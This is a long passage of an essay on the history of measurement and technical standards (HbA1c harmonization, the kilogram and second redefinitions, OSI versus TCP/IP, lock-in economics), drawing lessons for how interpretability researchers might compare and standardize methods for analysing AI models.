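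Early studies tried to align laboratories by sending them all the same sample with a known value and having them adjust their instruments to it. This failed for some methods. The processing that preserves blood for storage can also make it behave differently from a patient's fresh blood, and the effect varies with the method. An instrument could therefore measure the processed sample correctly but give wrong results for patients. NGSP worked with manufacturers instead. Each manufacturer compared its results on fresh blood with those of reference laboratories matched to the DCCT method, then adjusted its product before hospitals used it. In 1993, half of the surveyed laboratories reported their results as HbA1c or its equivalent. Little's *Glycated Hemoglobin Standardization* reports that 98% did by the end of 2002.

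Weykamp's 2013 review, *HbA1c*, calls this *harmonization*, meaning that laboratories adjust their methods to agree with a comparison method chosen more or less arbitrarily. *Standardization* in the strict sense means calibrating them against a reference procedure that has higher metrological rank and measures a defined quantity. Harmonization produces agreement only among laboratories that share the comparison method. Japan and Sweden each harmonized to a method of their own. *The IFCC Reference Measurement System for HbA1c* (Weykamp, John and colleagues, 2008) found that the same blood read 7.00% in the United States, 6.64% in Japan and 6.12% in Sweden. A Swedish doctor who applied the American target of 7% without converting it would have undertreated patients.

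### Defining the molecule

The International Federation of Clinical Chemistry (IFCC) set up a working group in 1995 to define what the HbA1c test should measure. The group defined HbA1c as haemoglobin with glucose irreversibly bound to the amino acid valine at the start of one or both of its two beta chains, whether or not it also carried glucose elsewhere. It also made reference materials by mixing pure HbA1c with pure glucose-free haemoglobin in known proportions, so the correct result for each mixture was known. In the reference procedure, which the federation approved in 2001, an enzyme cuts the haemoglobin into fragments, and the laboratory measures the end fragments with glucose and those without.

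The new procedure gave results 1.5 to 2 percentage points lower than the American ones, according to NGSP's *International Federation of Clinical Chemistry (IFCC) Standardization of HbA1c*. The DCCT method had been less specific and had counted other things as HbA1c. To avoid confusion between two sets of percentages, the IFCC recommended in 2007 that laboratories report its results in millimoles of HbA1c per mole of haemoglobin, which means molecules per thousand. The conversion is

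NGSP % = 0.0915 × IFCC (mmol/mol) + 2.15

A result of 53 mmol/mol converts to 0.0915 × 53 + 2.15 = 7.0%. Because 53 mmol/mol is 53 per thousand, it would have been 5.3% if written as a plain percentage, and a patient used to seeing 7 might have mistaken that for a great improvement.

Converting the ohm took only a multiplication, but this equation also adds a constant, so blood with no HbA1c would read 2.15%. Few people have levels near zero, but the constant also affects error limits. If a laboratory's result is off by 1 mmol/mol at 53, the error is 1.9% on the IFCC scale but 1.3% (0.09 in 7.0) on the American NGSP scale. The American figure is smaller only because the constant makes the total larger. Weykamp therefore limits scatter within a laboratory to less than 3% in IFCC units and less than 2% in NGSP units. A regulator who copied a percentage limit from one scale to the other would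 unintentionally change how strict it was.

Replacing the old numbers proved harder than correcting them. The IFCC and the main diabetes organizations agreed in 2007 that the IFCC procedure was the only valid anchor and that laboratories should report results in both mmol/mol and percentages. Weykamp writes that doing so for every patient is impractical and that many laboratories report only one unit. British clinics made mmol/mol their standard unit on 1 June 2011, according to *Measurement of HbA1c in multicentre diabetes trials*, while American clinics kept percentages. Japan's diabetes society decided to add 0.4 to its old values to match the American scale. From July 2010, according to Nankodo's *HbA1cの国際標準化に伴う表記法の変更*, Japanese researchers used the new values in English-language papers while Japanese clinics kept the old ones in everyday care. Until the official notation changed in April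 2012, a number such as 6.5% could therefore mean different things in a Japanese doctor's journals and in the patient's file.

Agreement between laboratories is now good, though incomplete. In a 2024 survey reported by NGSP, results for the same blood varied between laboratories by 2.6 to 3.0% (one standard deviation, as a share of the average), while the goal is under 2.5%. At a reading of 7.0%, this is about 0.2 percentage points, and clinicians usually treat a change of 0.5 as meaningful. *Impact of Variation between Assays and Reference Intervals* describes a European trial of 2,166 laboratories in 17 countries, which found little overall bias but some remaining scatter.

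HbA1c is still an imperfect guide to blood sugar. In a study of 507 people, it accounted for 84% of the variation in average glucose, as measured by continuous monitors and finger-prick tests. If a patient's red cells die early, glucose has had less time to accumulate on them, and the result comes out too low. Even excellent laboratories that agree on a reading would miss this. In Weykamp's example, a reading of 43 mmol/mol suggests a high risk of diabetes in someone whose red cells are short-lived and a low risk in someone whose cells last longer.

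### Commercial need, distrust and reproducibility

Historians tend to explain such standards by the people who needed them. Hunt writes that Thomson called for the committee amid conflicts over rival standards and rising demands from the telegraph industry. *Agents in the Ether*, a review in *Inference*, summarizes the wider thesis of Hunt's book as the view that technology pushes science along, so that telegraph wires came before the mature theory of electromagnetism. Theodore Porter argues in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) that experts turn from their own judgement to fixed rules of measurement mainly when outsiders have begun to doubt them. Simon Schaffer stresses how much work and persuasion it took to make the British unit prevail. Graeme Gooday agrees in *The Morals of Measurement* (2004) that "there was nothing inevitable" about its victory over Siemens's unit.

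Measurement scientists usually put reproducibility first. The Bureau of Standards mentions the demands of industry, but it begins its explanation of the new definitions of the 1890s with the better apparatus and methods that had brought laboratories' results into much closer agreement. NGSP likewise cites studies from before 1993 showing that laboratories could align their tests.

These two cases suggest that need determined when a reference was agreed. In 1993 a trial ended and gave doctors an HbA1c target to apply, though the chemistry of haemoglobin had not changed. But need was not enough without a workable reference. Telegraph companies had wanted to compare resistances for years, and could not do so with miles of copper wire because copper varied. Reproducibility did not settle the choice of reference either, since laboratories could reproduce both a mercury column and a coil. The 1881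 congress combined the British definition with Siemens's material, which looks more like a compromise than a judgment about precision.

Porter's account fits the later history of HbA1c better than its beginning. In 1993, doctors wanted to use a number, and there is little sign that anyone accused laboratories of bad faith. But a 1998 European directive required manufacturers of medical tests to make their results traceable to a higher-ranking reference where one was available. Once the IFCC procedure existed, a company selling HbA1c tests in Europe had to make its results traceable to that procedure, whether or not customers already trusted the results.

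### Keeping the reference and converting old results

Early agreement did little harm in either case because the reference stayed the same long enough for people to work out later how wrong it had been. The committee's coils held their value well enough for later experimenters to measure them against mercury, although the surviving coils have since drifted. The DCCT's assay was still running when NGSP began. If the trial's laboratory had closed in 1993, its results would have been much harder to connect to anyone else's.

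The IFCC checked stability routinely. Its network of 14 reference laboratories measured shared samples twice a year. The laboratories tried out each yearly batch of calibration material in its first year, used it in its second, and tested it for drift in its third. Weykamp and colleagues report that the network rejected one of ten new batches because it was off by 3.6 mmol/mol, when the limit was 1.2. They also recalculated the American equivalent of 53 mmol/mol in each of 12 studies between 2001 and 2006. It stayed between 6.96% and 7.05%, with no trend. The Japanese equivalent fell by 0.03 percentage points a year, too slowly for a single comparison to show.

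The other requirement was a way to convert old results. Agreement alone could not provide one, because the old and new measurements have to rise and fall together. For HbA1c, the American and IFCC results have a correlation of 0.999, partly because glucose binds to other places on haemoglobin in proportion to the amount at the defined place. Even a test that captures all of this glucose can therefore be calibrated to report HbA1c. If the amount bound elsewhere had varied independently from patient to patient, two people with the same old reading could have had different new ones, and no equation could have converted both correctly. Conversion does fail for some patients. A few adults have large amounts of fetal haemoglobin, which lowers the readings of certain methods, and the standard equation cannot correct for it.

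Interpretability researchers can meet the first requirement more easily, since an exact copy of a model's weights does not drift. Whether they can convert results between methods will depend on the kind of result. If two probes score the same activations and their scores rise together, an analyst could fit an equation like the one for HbA1c. But if one method gives a circuit of 20 components and another gives 35, no formula turns the first list into the second. The analyst would have to run the new method on the old model, which is possible as long as someone has kept the weights, the inputs and a record of the original procedure.

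## The kilogram and the second: written conditions for changing a standard

The electrical engineers and the diabetes doctors agreed on a reference first and found its error later. The metrologists who wanted to replace the kilogram could look for errors before adopting a new definition, because the old kilogram still served nearly everyone well enough. In 2005 they wrote down what laboratories had to achieve before the definition could change. They revised the list twice, judged the conditions met in 2017, and switched to the new definition in 2019, with a temporary arrangement to cover the remaining disagreement. A longer list of conditions now applies to redefining the second.

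### Two ways to measure the Planck constant

Until 2019 a kilogram was the mass of a platinum-iridium cylinder, the international prototype, which the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM) keeps near Paris. If the cylinder lost a little metal, its mass was still one kilogram by definition, and the mass of every other object, measured in kilograms, rose slightly. The ampere, the mole and the candela depended on the kilogram and would have shifted with it.

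Metrologists wanted to base the kilogram on the Planck constant, h, which links the energy of light to its frequency. They had two ways of connecting it to a mass. One is the Kibble balance, or "watt balance" in older documents. An electric current I in a coil produces a magnetic force that holds up a mass m against gravity g. The force also depends on the strength of the magnet and the length of the wire, which are hard to measure. The experimenters therefore move the same coil past the same magnet at a speed v and record the voltage U that this produces. The magnet and the wire affect both steps equally and cancel out, which leaves m = UI / gv. Two quantum effects let a laboratory express voltage and current through h and some frequencies, and the equation becomes

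m = k f₁ f₂ h / 4gv

where f₁ and f₂ are microwave frequencies and k is a product of whole numbers. While the prototype defined the kilogram, experimenters put in a known mass and solved for h. Now that h has a fixed value, they can solve for the mass.

The other method, X-ray crystal density, counts the atoms in a one-kilogram sphere of silicon. A silicon crystal is made of identical tiny cubes, each containing eight atoms. Researchers measure the cube's width a with X-rays and the sphere's volume V with lasers, so the number of atoms is 8V/a³, or about 2 × 10²⁵. Other experiments have measured the ratio of a silicon atom's mass to h, so weighing the sphere gives a value for h too.

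A slightly tilted coil or a bad measurement of local gravity can cause errors with a Kibble balance. With a silicon sphere, errors can come from flaws in the crystal or a film of oxide on its surface. None of these faults would affect both methods, so if the methods agree, it is much less likely that either has a large hidden error.

### The conditions of 2005, 2010 and 2013

In 2005, the Consultative Committee for Mass and Related Quantities (CCM), which advises on the kilogram, was considering a proposal to redefine it as early as 2007. The committee's *Conditions for a new definition of the kilogram* (2005) noted that existing experiments differed by up to 1 part in 10⁶, which is 1 milligram in a kilogram. The best mass standards in industry and trade were good to about 8 parts in 10⁸, or 80 micrograms (µg).

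Mass is proportional to h in the equation above, so an error in the fixed value of h would cause the same relative error in every mass. A value wrong by 1 part in 10⁷ would have shifted the world's kilograms by 100 µg, more than the uncertainty of those industrial standards. The proposal included a "conventional value" for the prototype's mass, which the committee feared would have undesirable consequences for the whole system of units. The committee asked for a delay and listed the conditions to be met first.

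The first list was vague about numbers. CCM's *Considerations on a new definition of the kilogram* (2010) made it much more exact, and CCM's *On a new definition of the kilogram* (2013) gave the final version:

| | 2005 | 2010 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments | A "sufficient number", independent of each other | At least three, including both methods | At least three, including both methods |
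| Relative uncertainty | Best one within 2 parts in 10⁸ | All three within 5 parts in 10⁸, one within 2 | All three within 5 parts in 10⁸, one within 2 |
| Agreement | No significant unresolved discrepancies | Consistent at the 95% level of confidence | Consistent |
| Link to the prototype | Continued use of the prototype to keep mass standards uniform | BIPM's own prototypes traceable to it | BIPM's standards and those in the experiments compared with it as directly as possible |
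| Passing on the unit | Written instructions | A pool of reference standards at BIPM | Validated procedures |

If only two experiments were required and they disagreed, nobody could tell which was wrong. Requiring a third gives at least a hint. But three Kibble balances could share a fault, as Regnault's air thermometers could, which is a reason to require both methods.

The limits on uncertainty fit the needs of people who use weights. Five parts in 10⁸ is 50 µg in a kilogram, somewhat better than the best industrial standards of 2005. The stricter limit of 20 µg matches what the committee wanted laboratories to achieve after the change, when they would have to produce a kilogram from h and pass it on to customers. The committee also considered statements from OIML and CECIP, the European weighing industry association.

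But each laboratory estimates its own uncertainty, and can only include errors it has thought of. The condition on agreement tests those estimates. If two laboratories each report a value with an uncertainty of 20 µg, and the values are 150 µg apart, at least one laboratory has overlooked something.

The two independent methods could agree and still both be wrong, because both relied on mass standards that laboratories had calibrated, directly or through BIPM, against the same prototype. If BIPM's working copies had gained 50 µg without anyone noticing, the Kibble balances would have given a value for h that was too low by 5 parts in 10⁸, and the silicon spheres would have given a value too low by the same amount. Weighing the mass standards against the prototype again was the way to catch such an error, and it also ensured that a kilogram after the change would be as close as possible to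 a kilogram before it.

Almost no one has a Kibble balance, and the last row of the table concerns the people who don't. A maker of laboratory weights can use a definition in terms of h only if some laboratory can turn it into a calibrated piece of metal. BIPM calls its instructions for doing this a *mise en pratique*. By 2013, laboratories had to show that these instructions worked, whereas earlier it had been enough to write them.

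### The missing word of 2017

In *For a new definition of the kilogram in 2018* (2017), the CCM reviewed its four conditions and declared them met. But it had reworded one. The 2013 text required three experiments to "yield consistent values" of the Planck constant, while the 2017 text mentions only experiments that "yield values" within the limits on uncertainty. A few lines later, the committee acknowledged that the most recent results with uncertainties below 5 parts in 10⁸ failed the standard chi-squared test.

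To apply this test, a statistician takes each result's distance from the weighted average, divides it by that result's stated uncertainty, squares the quotient and adds up the squares. If the laboratories have estimated their errors well, the total should be close to the number of results minus one. A much larger total means the results are more scattered than the stated uncertainties can explain.

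One could still argue that the experiments satisfied the 2013 condition, since three of them may have agreed even if the full set did not. The committee did not argue this in its recommendation. It wrote that it expected the final value of h and its uncertainty to suit "even the most demanding applications". It also asked laboratories that could realize the new kilogram not to rely on their own results yet.

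This was a reasonable decision, though it shows that a committee can relax its own written conditions. The committee had to weigh a remaining disagreement against the trouble of delaying a reform that governments and laboratories had been planning for years. Because it had published the earlier conditions, anyone could see which one it had relaxed, and it reported the failed test in the same document that recommended going ahead.

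### The consensus value after 2019

The new definition took effect on 20 May 2019. In principle, any laboratory with a Kibble balance or a silicon sphere could then make its own kilogram, but weights from different countries might have differed by more than the uncertainties on their certificates. Laboratories therefore use a shared *consensus value*, based on the latest three international comparisons, and countries without an experiment of their own get the same value through BIPM's calibration service.

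Ten laboratories took part in the third comparison, according to BIPM. Six used Kibble balances, China's used a related device called a joule balance, and three used silicon spheres. The combined results of the three comparisons, as BIPM lists them, put the mass of the old prototype slightly below a kilogram:

| Comparison | Mass of the prototype | Standard uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 1 kg − 18.8 µg | 8.1 µg |
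| 2021 | 1 kg − 15.2 µg | 7.4 µg |
| 2024 | 1 kg − 10.7 µg | 6.4 µg |

Their average is about −15 µg. For 2026, metrologists moved the consensus value from −7 µg to −12 µg, a step of 5 µg instead of the 8 µg needed to match the average. The *2100 Lab Metrology Info Hour* from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives the new value a standard uncertainty of 20 µg. A weight that exactly matched the prototype now has an official mass of 0.999999988 kg. Few users will notice, since even the best industrial standards of 2005 were uncertain by more than six times that difference.

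The arrangement somewhat resembles the "conventional value" that worried the committee in 2005. In both cases metrologists fix the constant and then use an agreed number to keep everyday mass measurements consistent. But in 2005 that number would have had to mask disagreements of up to 1,000 µg, and waiting until 2019 reduced the correction to a small fraction of that.

The committee also wrote conditions for ending the consensus value, listed in CCM's *To address lack of agreement between current realisations of the kilogram* (2023). In several respects they are stricter than the conditions for the redefinition itself. At least five experiments must be consistent with the combined result of a comparison, each with an uncertainty of 40 parts in 10⁹ (40 µg in a kilogram) or better, and three of the five must reach 20 parts in 10⁹. The experiments must include two independent methods and stay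 consistent over two successive comparisons. The consensus value must also be within 5 parts in 10⁹ of the latest comparison's result.

The comparisons of 2019 and 2021 did not meet these conditions. On the figures above, the 2024 comparison would meet the last condition, since the three-comparison average and the latest result are 4.2 µg apart, but the consensus value is still in use. Requiring two successive comparisons is a useful addition to the earlier lists, because laboratories can agree once by luck or because one of them has just corrected an error that will return in another form.

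### The second: mandatory criteria and fulfilment levels

The second has a different problem from the kilogram. Its definition works very well, but optical clocks are now more accurate. Since 1967 a second has been defined as 9,192,631,770 cycles of the microwave radiation that corresponds to a particular change in a caesium atom. Optical clocks use visible or near-visible light, which oscillates tens of thousands of times faster and so divides time more finely. The General Conference on Weights and Measures (CGPM), where BIPM's member states vote, noted in *On the future redefinition of the second* (2022) that optical clocks were up to 100 times more accurate than the caesium definition.

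*Roadmap towards the redefinition of the second* (Dimarcq, Gertsvolf and colleagues, 2023) provides a checklist for judging readiness. Laboratories must satisfy the *mandatory criteria* before the definition changes. *Ancillary conditions* would make the change more useful or easier to accept. Besides the accuracy of clocks, the list covers whether users will have access to the new second, whether companies sell optical clocks, and whether the definition leaves room for better clocks later. For each mandatory criterion, the group estimated a *fulfilment level*, or how far laboratories had progressed towards meeting it. A committee can use these levels as an index of readiness and see which requirement is delaying the change, although they are expert estimates and not measurements.

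One criterion requires laboratories to compare clocks of the same type, built in different places, with an uncertainty below 5 × 10⁻¹⁸. An error of that size would add up to one second in about 6 billion years. Another requires optical clocks to contribute regularly to International Atomic Time, the worldwide average of atomic clocks that BIPM computes, with uncertainties below those of the current caesium standards. The best caesium standards have uncertainties a little over 10⁻¹⁶. The second criterion is partly about reliability, since a clock that is very accurate but often out of order cannot keep the world's time.

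*Roadmap towards the redefinition of the second* sets an overall target of realizing the new second to about 10⁻¹⁸, and at that level a clock's height matters. According to general relativity, a clock runs faster by about 1 part in 10¹⁶ for every metre it is raised, so raising it one centimetre changes its rate by about 10⁻¹⁸. Two perfect clocks in different cities would appear to disagree if the recorded height of one were wrong by a few centimetres, so the roadmap also covers knowledge of the Earth's gravity.

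The Consultative Committee for Time and Frequency (CCTF) reviewed progress in *On the actions to progress on the roadmap for the redefinition* (2025). Laboratories had not yet achieved the 5 × 10⁻¹⁸ comparison, optical clocks were not contributing to atomic time as required, and some comparisons between optical clocks showed "noticeable inconsistencies". The committee still thought laboratories could realistically meet these criteria by 2030 if they coordinated their work.

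It had also found no consensus on what the new definition should be. The options are to define the second by a single atom, as in 1967, or by a combination of several. More accurate clocks alone cannot settle this, because several atoms may eventually pass every test. Regnault's comparability test likewise gave no way to choose among candidates that passed it.

Choosing a single atom risks choosing too soon. *A definition of the SI second based on several optical transitions* (2024) warns that the chosen atom may be obsolete within a couple of decades. If metrologists then kept it for half a century, scientists would compare newer clocks with each other more accurately than with the official second, and the reform would have lost much of its purpose. They could instead redefine the second every decade or two, but it takes about that long to agree on a definition. The paper proposes a number,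 calculated from all the measured frequency ratios between clocks, that would have to fall significantly before anyone changed the definition again.

Historical research on the 1967 decision suggests that the choice will not be purely technical. In the programme of *Special Session*, an April 2026 conference meeting about the second, Gaëtano Mileti of the University of Neuchâtel describes how laboratories learned to compare early atomic clocks. Those comparisons were vital in showing that the clocks were mature enough, but the decision to adopt caesium also depended on negotiations between institutions and on strategic concerns.

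### The General Conference of October 2026

In 2022 the General Conference asked for a proposal, in time for its 2026 meeting, on which atom or group of atoms should define the second. According to BIPM's minutes of a June 2025 meeting, the CCTF's president, Noël Dimarcq, explained that no major decision would be possible in 2026 because experts had not agreed on the type of definition or on the atom. The shortlist then had two or three single atoms and one combination, and Dimarcq did not think the combination would be ready before 2030.

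The General Conference met in Versailles from 13 to 15 October 2026 and discussed the future redefinition of the second. The second is still based on caesium, and the target for a decision is 2030. Press reports have sometimes been more definite than the CCTF, which makes the change depend on agreement about the atom and on meeting every mandatory criterion. For example, the headline of Ruher (2026) is *La seconde va être redéfinie d'ici 2030* ("The second will be redefined by 2030").

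The same conference made a large change to official time with much less delay. Since 1972 timekeepers have added 27 leap seconds to Coordinated Universal Time (UTC) to keep it within 0.9 seconds of the Earth's rotation. *国际计量大会决定取消闰秒* (罗, 2026) reports that the conference voted to stop these adjustments from 20 May 2027 and to let the difference grow to as much as an hour. BIPM's *28th meeting of the CGPM* (2026) lists this as Resolution 5, on the technical actions needed to ensure the continuity of UTC.

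Timekeepers had expected to make the change in about 2035. They brought it forward because the Earth's rotation meant they might soon have to remove a second for the first time, and industry tests found that most commercial equipment could not handle this correctly. In the June 2025 discussion, Dimarcq said that users urgently needed a continuous UTC but had no urgent need for a new definition of the second. As with the ohm and HbA1c, need strongly influenced the timing. The careful criteria for redefining the second are easier to follow because waiting causes users so little trouble.

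Resolution 6 concerns time on the Moon, where clocks run at a slightly different rate than on Earth. BIPM's minutes from March 2026 record that experts had considered a decision on a single lunar time scale "not mature". They could not agree whether to define it at the Moon's surface or at its centre, so the draft resolution of January 2026 recommended neither. It concentrated on standardizing the link between lunar time and UTC, so that different lunar clocks could be compared while metrologists continued to debate the scale. Participants at a February workshop added that, if the scale refers to the surface, scientists should set the reference level from internationally recognized measurements instead of letting the first mission to land decide it.

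### Conditions without an agreed quantity or national laboratories

An interpretability researcher could object that these lists set conditions for replacing a good standard with a better one, and interpretability has no standard to replace. Metrologists already agreed on what mass was. They had a prototype to compare things with and a shared bureau that governments had supported since signing a treaty in 1875.

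The objection is right about some of the conditions. No one can compare a new explanation of a language model with an official old one, although a network with a deliberately built-in mechanism could partly serve as the reference. The numerical limits do not transfer either. Fifty micrograms was a sensible limit because people knew how accurately industry weighed things, but an auditor would have to derive a limit from the decision that depends on the result.

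Agreement between independent methods is still a sensible condition, but it is harder to apply in interpretability. When a Kibble balance and a silicon sphere give different values for the Planck constant, somebody has made a mistake, because the constant has only one value. If two analysts name different components of the bank's loan model, both may be right, because they may have answered slightly different questions. They would first have to agree on a narrow question, such as which components change the decision when switched off. They would also have to check that their methods are independent. Two circuit-finding programs that both copy activations between runs may share most of their assumptions, and so be more like two Kibble balances than a balance and a sphere.

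A consensus value would work only for numerical results such as probe scores, since nobody can average two circuits.

Other conditions need much less background. Teams can estimate their errors before they see each other's results, then check whether the results differ by more than those estimates. They can repeat the comparison later to see whether the agreement lasts. People who did not invent a method can try to follow its written instructions. None of this requires an agreed theory or many laboratories, since only ten took part in the latest comparison of kilograms. Someone would have to organize the work, but the HbA1c network shows that a professional federation can do that, so the organizer need not be a treaty organization.

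Interpretability researchers could also publish their conditions before they run the comparison. This takes almost no effort, and it makes any later change in the conditions easy to spot, as with the word "consistent" in 2017.

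## Computer network protocols: the costs of standardizing too early and too late

Metrologists could take their time redefining the kilogram because the old standard still worked. Engineers who wanted to connect different makes of computer in the 1970s had no working standard. They needed a common *protocol*, a set of rules for how machines format messages, address them and recover when one is lost. Committees at the international standards bodies wrote one family of protocols, Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), mostly before anyone had used them. Researchers funded by the US Defense Department ran another, TCP/IP, on a working network and changed it when something broke. By the mid-1990s TCP/IP had become dominant, even though the US government had ordered its agencies to buy OSI products.

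### OSI on paper, TCP/IP in use

The historian Andrew Russell tells the story in IEEE Spectrum's *OSI* (2013). Both protocol families used *packet switching*, which sends a message as small, separate blocks. Telephone companies wanted to set up a connection before sending any packets, as in a phone call, while many computer researchers preferred *datagrams*, packets that travel independently. In 1975 an international group of researchers proposed a datagram protocol to the telecommunications standards body, which rejected it as too risky and untested. Vint Cerf, the group's chairman, resigned and went to ARPA, the Defense Department's research agency. He and Robert Kahn had published the basic design of TCP in 1974, and they developed it further among a small community of ARPA contractors.

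Other members of the group joined a committee that ISO set up in 1977. Its chairman, Charles Bachman, began with a *reference model* that divides networking into seven layers, from cables (layer 1) to applications such as e-mail (layer 7). Committees would then write protocols for each layer, and every protocol had to go through four drafting stages. The computer and telephone engineers never settled their argument about datagrams, so they put both designs into OSI as options, which made it larger and more complicated. ISO published the reference model in 1984, and individual protocols followed.

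Meanwhile, people were using TCP/IP and finding its faults. David Clark, the MIT computer scientist who took charge of its architecture in 1981, gave an example in a 1988 interview (Pelkey 2010, *Interview of Dave Clark*). Designers had expected that if a lower layer corrected transmission errors, the applications above could ignore them. This seemed to work for remote login, because a person whose session froze just logged in again. E-mail was the first application that ran with nobody watching. Programmers found that keeping it running took about ten times as much work, by Clark's loose estimate, including adding timers they had thought the lower layer made unnecessary.

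Someone else complained to Clark that TCP was too complicated ever to run on a small computer, so Clark wrote a version of about 1,000 instructions to prove otherwise. He found that most of the complexity in a typical program came from serving many kinds of application, and that the protocol needed little code. His group adapted the small version for the PC, and MIT gave it away after it and a company failed to agree on a licence.

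Having no common standard also caused problems. Another MIT laboratory had its own protocols, called CHAOS, which improved quickly. Clark thought this was because no standards process held them up. But nobody outside MIT used them, and the two laboratories quarrelled for years before replacing them with TCP/IP.

### Government mandates for OSI

ARPA made its contractors adopt TCP/IP by ending support for the older protocol on 1 January 1983. Clark recalled that people understood the reasons but would have preferred to switch in some other year. The software already existed, ARPA had paid for much of it, and anyone who refused would lose their connection.

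The government's later order to adopt OSI had less to support it. In 1985 the US National Research Council advised the Defense Department to move from TCP/IP to OSI, and the department agreed. *A DoD Statement on OSIP* (Latham, 1988) set out a plan to make OSI an equal standard alongside TCP/IP, then the only mandatory one two years later. The civilian rule, GOSIP, specified which OSI protocols federal agencies had to buy. One of its purposes, according to the text NIST published, was "to stimulate the development of commercial products". So the government was requiring agencies to buy OSI products partly to bring those products into existence.

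GOSIP became a purchasing requirement in August 1990. That month, *Explaining the Role of GOSIP* (Cerf and Mills, 1990) described an immediate and total switch to OSI to the Internet's engineers as "unrealistic". TCP/IP had many users, vendors had sold few OSI products, and the committees had not finished the OSI standards for routing, network management and directories. A federal panel later concluded that no single family of protocols met all the government's needs. On its advice, NIST proposed to stop requiring OSI, and the Secretary of Commerce approved the revised standard in May 1995, less than five years after the requirement took effect (Federal Register, 1995).

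Withdrawing a mandate can take much longer. In *Announcing Approval of Withdrawal of Thirty-Three Federal Information Processing Standards (FIPS) Publications* (2000), NIST explained that some federal standards had fallen behind the industry standards they were based on, leaving agencies with rules that were "obsolete, but mandatory".

### The window between research and investment

A popular explanation of OSI's failure comes from Andrew Tanenbaum's textbook *Computer Networks*, in a passage that the blog post *A Critique of the OSI Model and Protocols* (2014) reproduces. Tanenbaum credits the idea to Clark and calls it "the apocalypse of the two elephants". The first elephant is the burst of papers and meetings when researchers discover a subject. The second is the billions that companies invest some time after that activity dies down. Tanenbaum's view is that standards should be written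 in the quiet period between the two. If people write a standard during the research, they may not understand the subject well enough. If they write it after companies have invested in different methods, the companies will ignore it. If investment follows closely on research, the people writing the standard get crushed between the elephants.

Clark's MIT home page, *David Clark*, lists "The Apocalypse of Two Elephants" with his comment "I never said that". The phrase may come from a talk he gave in July 1992. The slides, Clark (1992), *A Cloudy Crystal Ball*, have the alternate title "Apocalypse Now", and in them Clark calls OSI "the standards elephant of yesterday", but they contain no theory of a window for setting standards.

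The picture is useful whoever thought of it, though OSI fits it oddly. Its designers wrote the protocols too early, with little experience of running them, and finished too late, when universities were already using TCP/IP and vendors had begun to sell it. In 1989 Brian Carpenter, an OSI supporter, gave a talk called "Is OSI Too Late?" and received a standing ovation. A committee that starts early and works slowly can make both mistakes with the same standard, and starting later would correct only the first.

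Timing was not the only cause either. Companies had to buy paper copies of the OSI standards from ISO, while TCP/IP was free. An IEEE Spectrum article mostly blames ISO's open procedures, which gave every interested party a say, including IBM, whose delegates skilfully steered the work to suit the company. Chiappa (2013), replying on an Internet history mailing list, thought the article gave too little weight to TCP/IP's existing users, since a network is worth more when it reaches more people. *The Business of Internetworking* (2022) stresses the role of start-ups such as 3Com and Cisco, which met rapidly rising demand.

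Xerox's protocols, XNS, came from working systems, and many engineers considered them simpler than TCP/IP, but they still lost. Clark told Pelkey that Xerox had never released specifications for remote login or e-mail and had kept its printing protocol secret. Practical experience was evidently not enough if outsiders couldn't get the whole standard.

The reference model survived better than any other part of OSI. Its vocabulary was useful even to people who rejected the committee's methods, and engineers still say "layer 3" when they talk about routing, including on networks that use no OSI protocols.

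### Lock-in

Economists have studied why people stay with a standard once they have it. In "Clio and the Economics of QWERTY" (1985), Paul David argued that an inferior typewriter keyboard stayed in use because typists learned the layout that offices had, and offices bought machines with the layout that typists knew. He cited US Navy experiments in which typists who switched to August Dvorak's rival layout recovered the cost of retraining within ten days of full-time work.

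W. Brian Arthur gave the argument a mathematical form in "Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events" (1989). Suppose buyers arrive one at a time in random order. Half of them value technology A at 10 more than B, and the other half value B at 10 more than A. Each purchase of a technology adds 1 to its value for later buyers. At first everyone buys their favourite. But if A ever gets more than 10 buyers ahead by chance, everyone from then on will choose A, even people who prefer B. One technology is certain to get that far ahead eventually, and the order of arrival determines which. If B would have improved more with wide use, the market can settle permanently on the worse technology.

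Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis attacked the keyboard example in "The Fable of the Keys" (1990). They argued that the Navy's experiments were badly designed and that Dvorak himself was probably involved in them. A 1956 government study found that retraining typists on his layout was no better than giving them more practice on QWERTY. Liebowitz and Margolis also argued more generally that if a better standard would save people more than it costs to switch, somebody could make money by organizing the switch. When nobody does, the old standard may be good enough.

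The objection to the keyboard evidence is strong, and it should make anyone cautious about calling a surviving standard inferior. The general argument is weaker where the gains from a better standard are spread over many people. An entrepreneur can sell a better keyboard, but would find it much harder to charge everyone who benefits from a better way of reporting measurements.

### Excess inertia and who pays for standards

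Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner, in "Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation" (1985), showed that firms can stay with an old standard even when all of them would gain by switching. Suppose two firms would each gain 5 by switching together, but a firm that switched alone would lose 10. Neither knows how much the other wants to switch. Each should switch only if it thinks the chance that the other will follow is above two thirds, the point at which the expected gain (5 × 2/3) equals the expected loss (10 × 1/3). If both firms are less confident than that, neither switches, though both would have gained. Farrell and Saloner called this *excess inertia*. In their model, it disappears if firms know each other's preferences and all of them would gain by switching.

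In Tanenbaum's similar account of OSI, every company waited for another to go first. GOSIP could in principle have helped, since it showed all vendors at once that a very large customer intended to move. But the waiting was "excess" only if OSI would have left everyone better off, and vendors had good reason to doubt that. In later work, Farrell and Saloner also found the opposite problem, in which users rush to a new technology and strand those who stay behind. Michael Katz and Carl Shapiro showed in 1986 that a company that owns a new technology can overcome inertia by selling it cheaply to early users. ARPA did something similar for TCP/IP, though not for profit.

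*The Economics of Metrology and Measurement* (Swann, 2009), a review for the British government, explains why a public body might have to support research on measurement. This research is expensive to carry out, but its results are cheap to pass on. Many users benefit, and any one of them may find the cost too high even when the total benefit far exceeds it, so companies left to themselves will do too little of it. The argument is much weaker for everyday measurement, where the person who pays gets most of the benefit. Swann, an economist, expects the public role to shrink as an industry matures, perhaps to supplying reference materials.

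Swann gives another reason for public involvement that matters for the auditor of the bank's loan model. If only the supplier can measure a property on which its product does badly, the customer may never find out. Swann concludes that the means of measurement should stay open to everyone. An AI company with sole access to a model's activations is in much the same position as that supplier.

### Collingridge's dilemma

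David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) describes a problem for anyone who wants to regulate a technology. Early on, they can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, people have built so much around it that changing it is slow and expensive.

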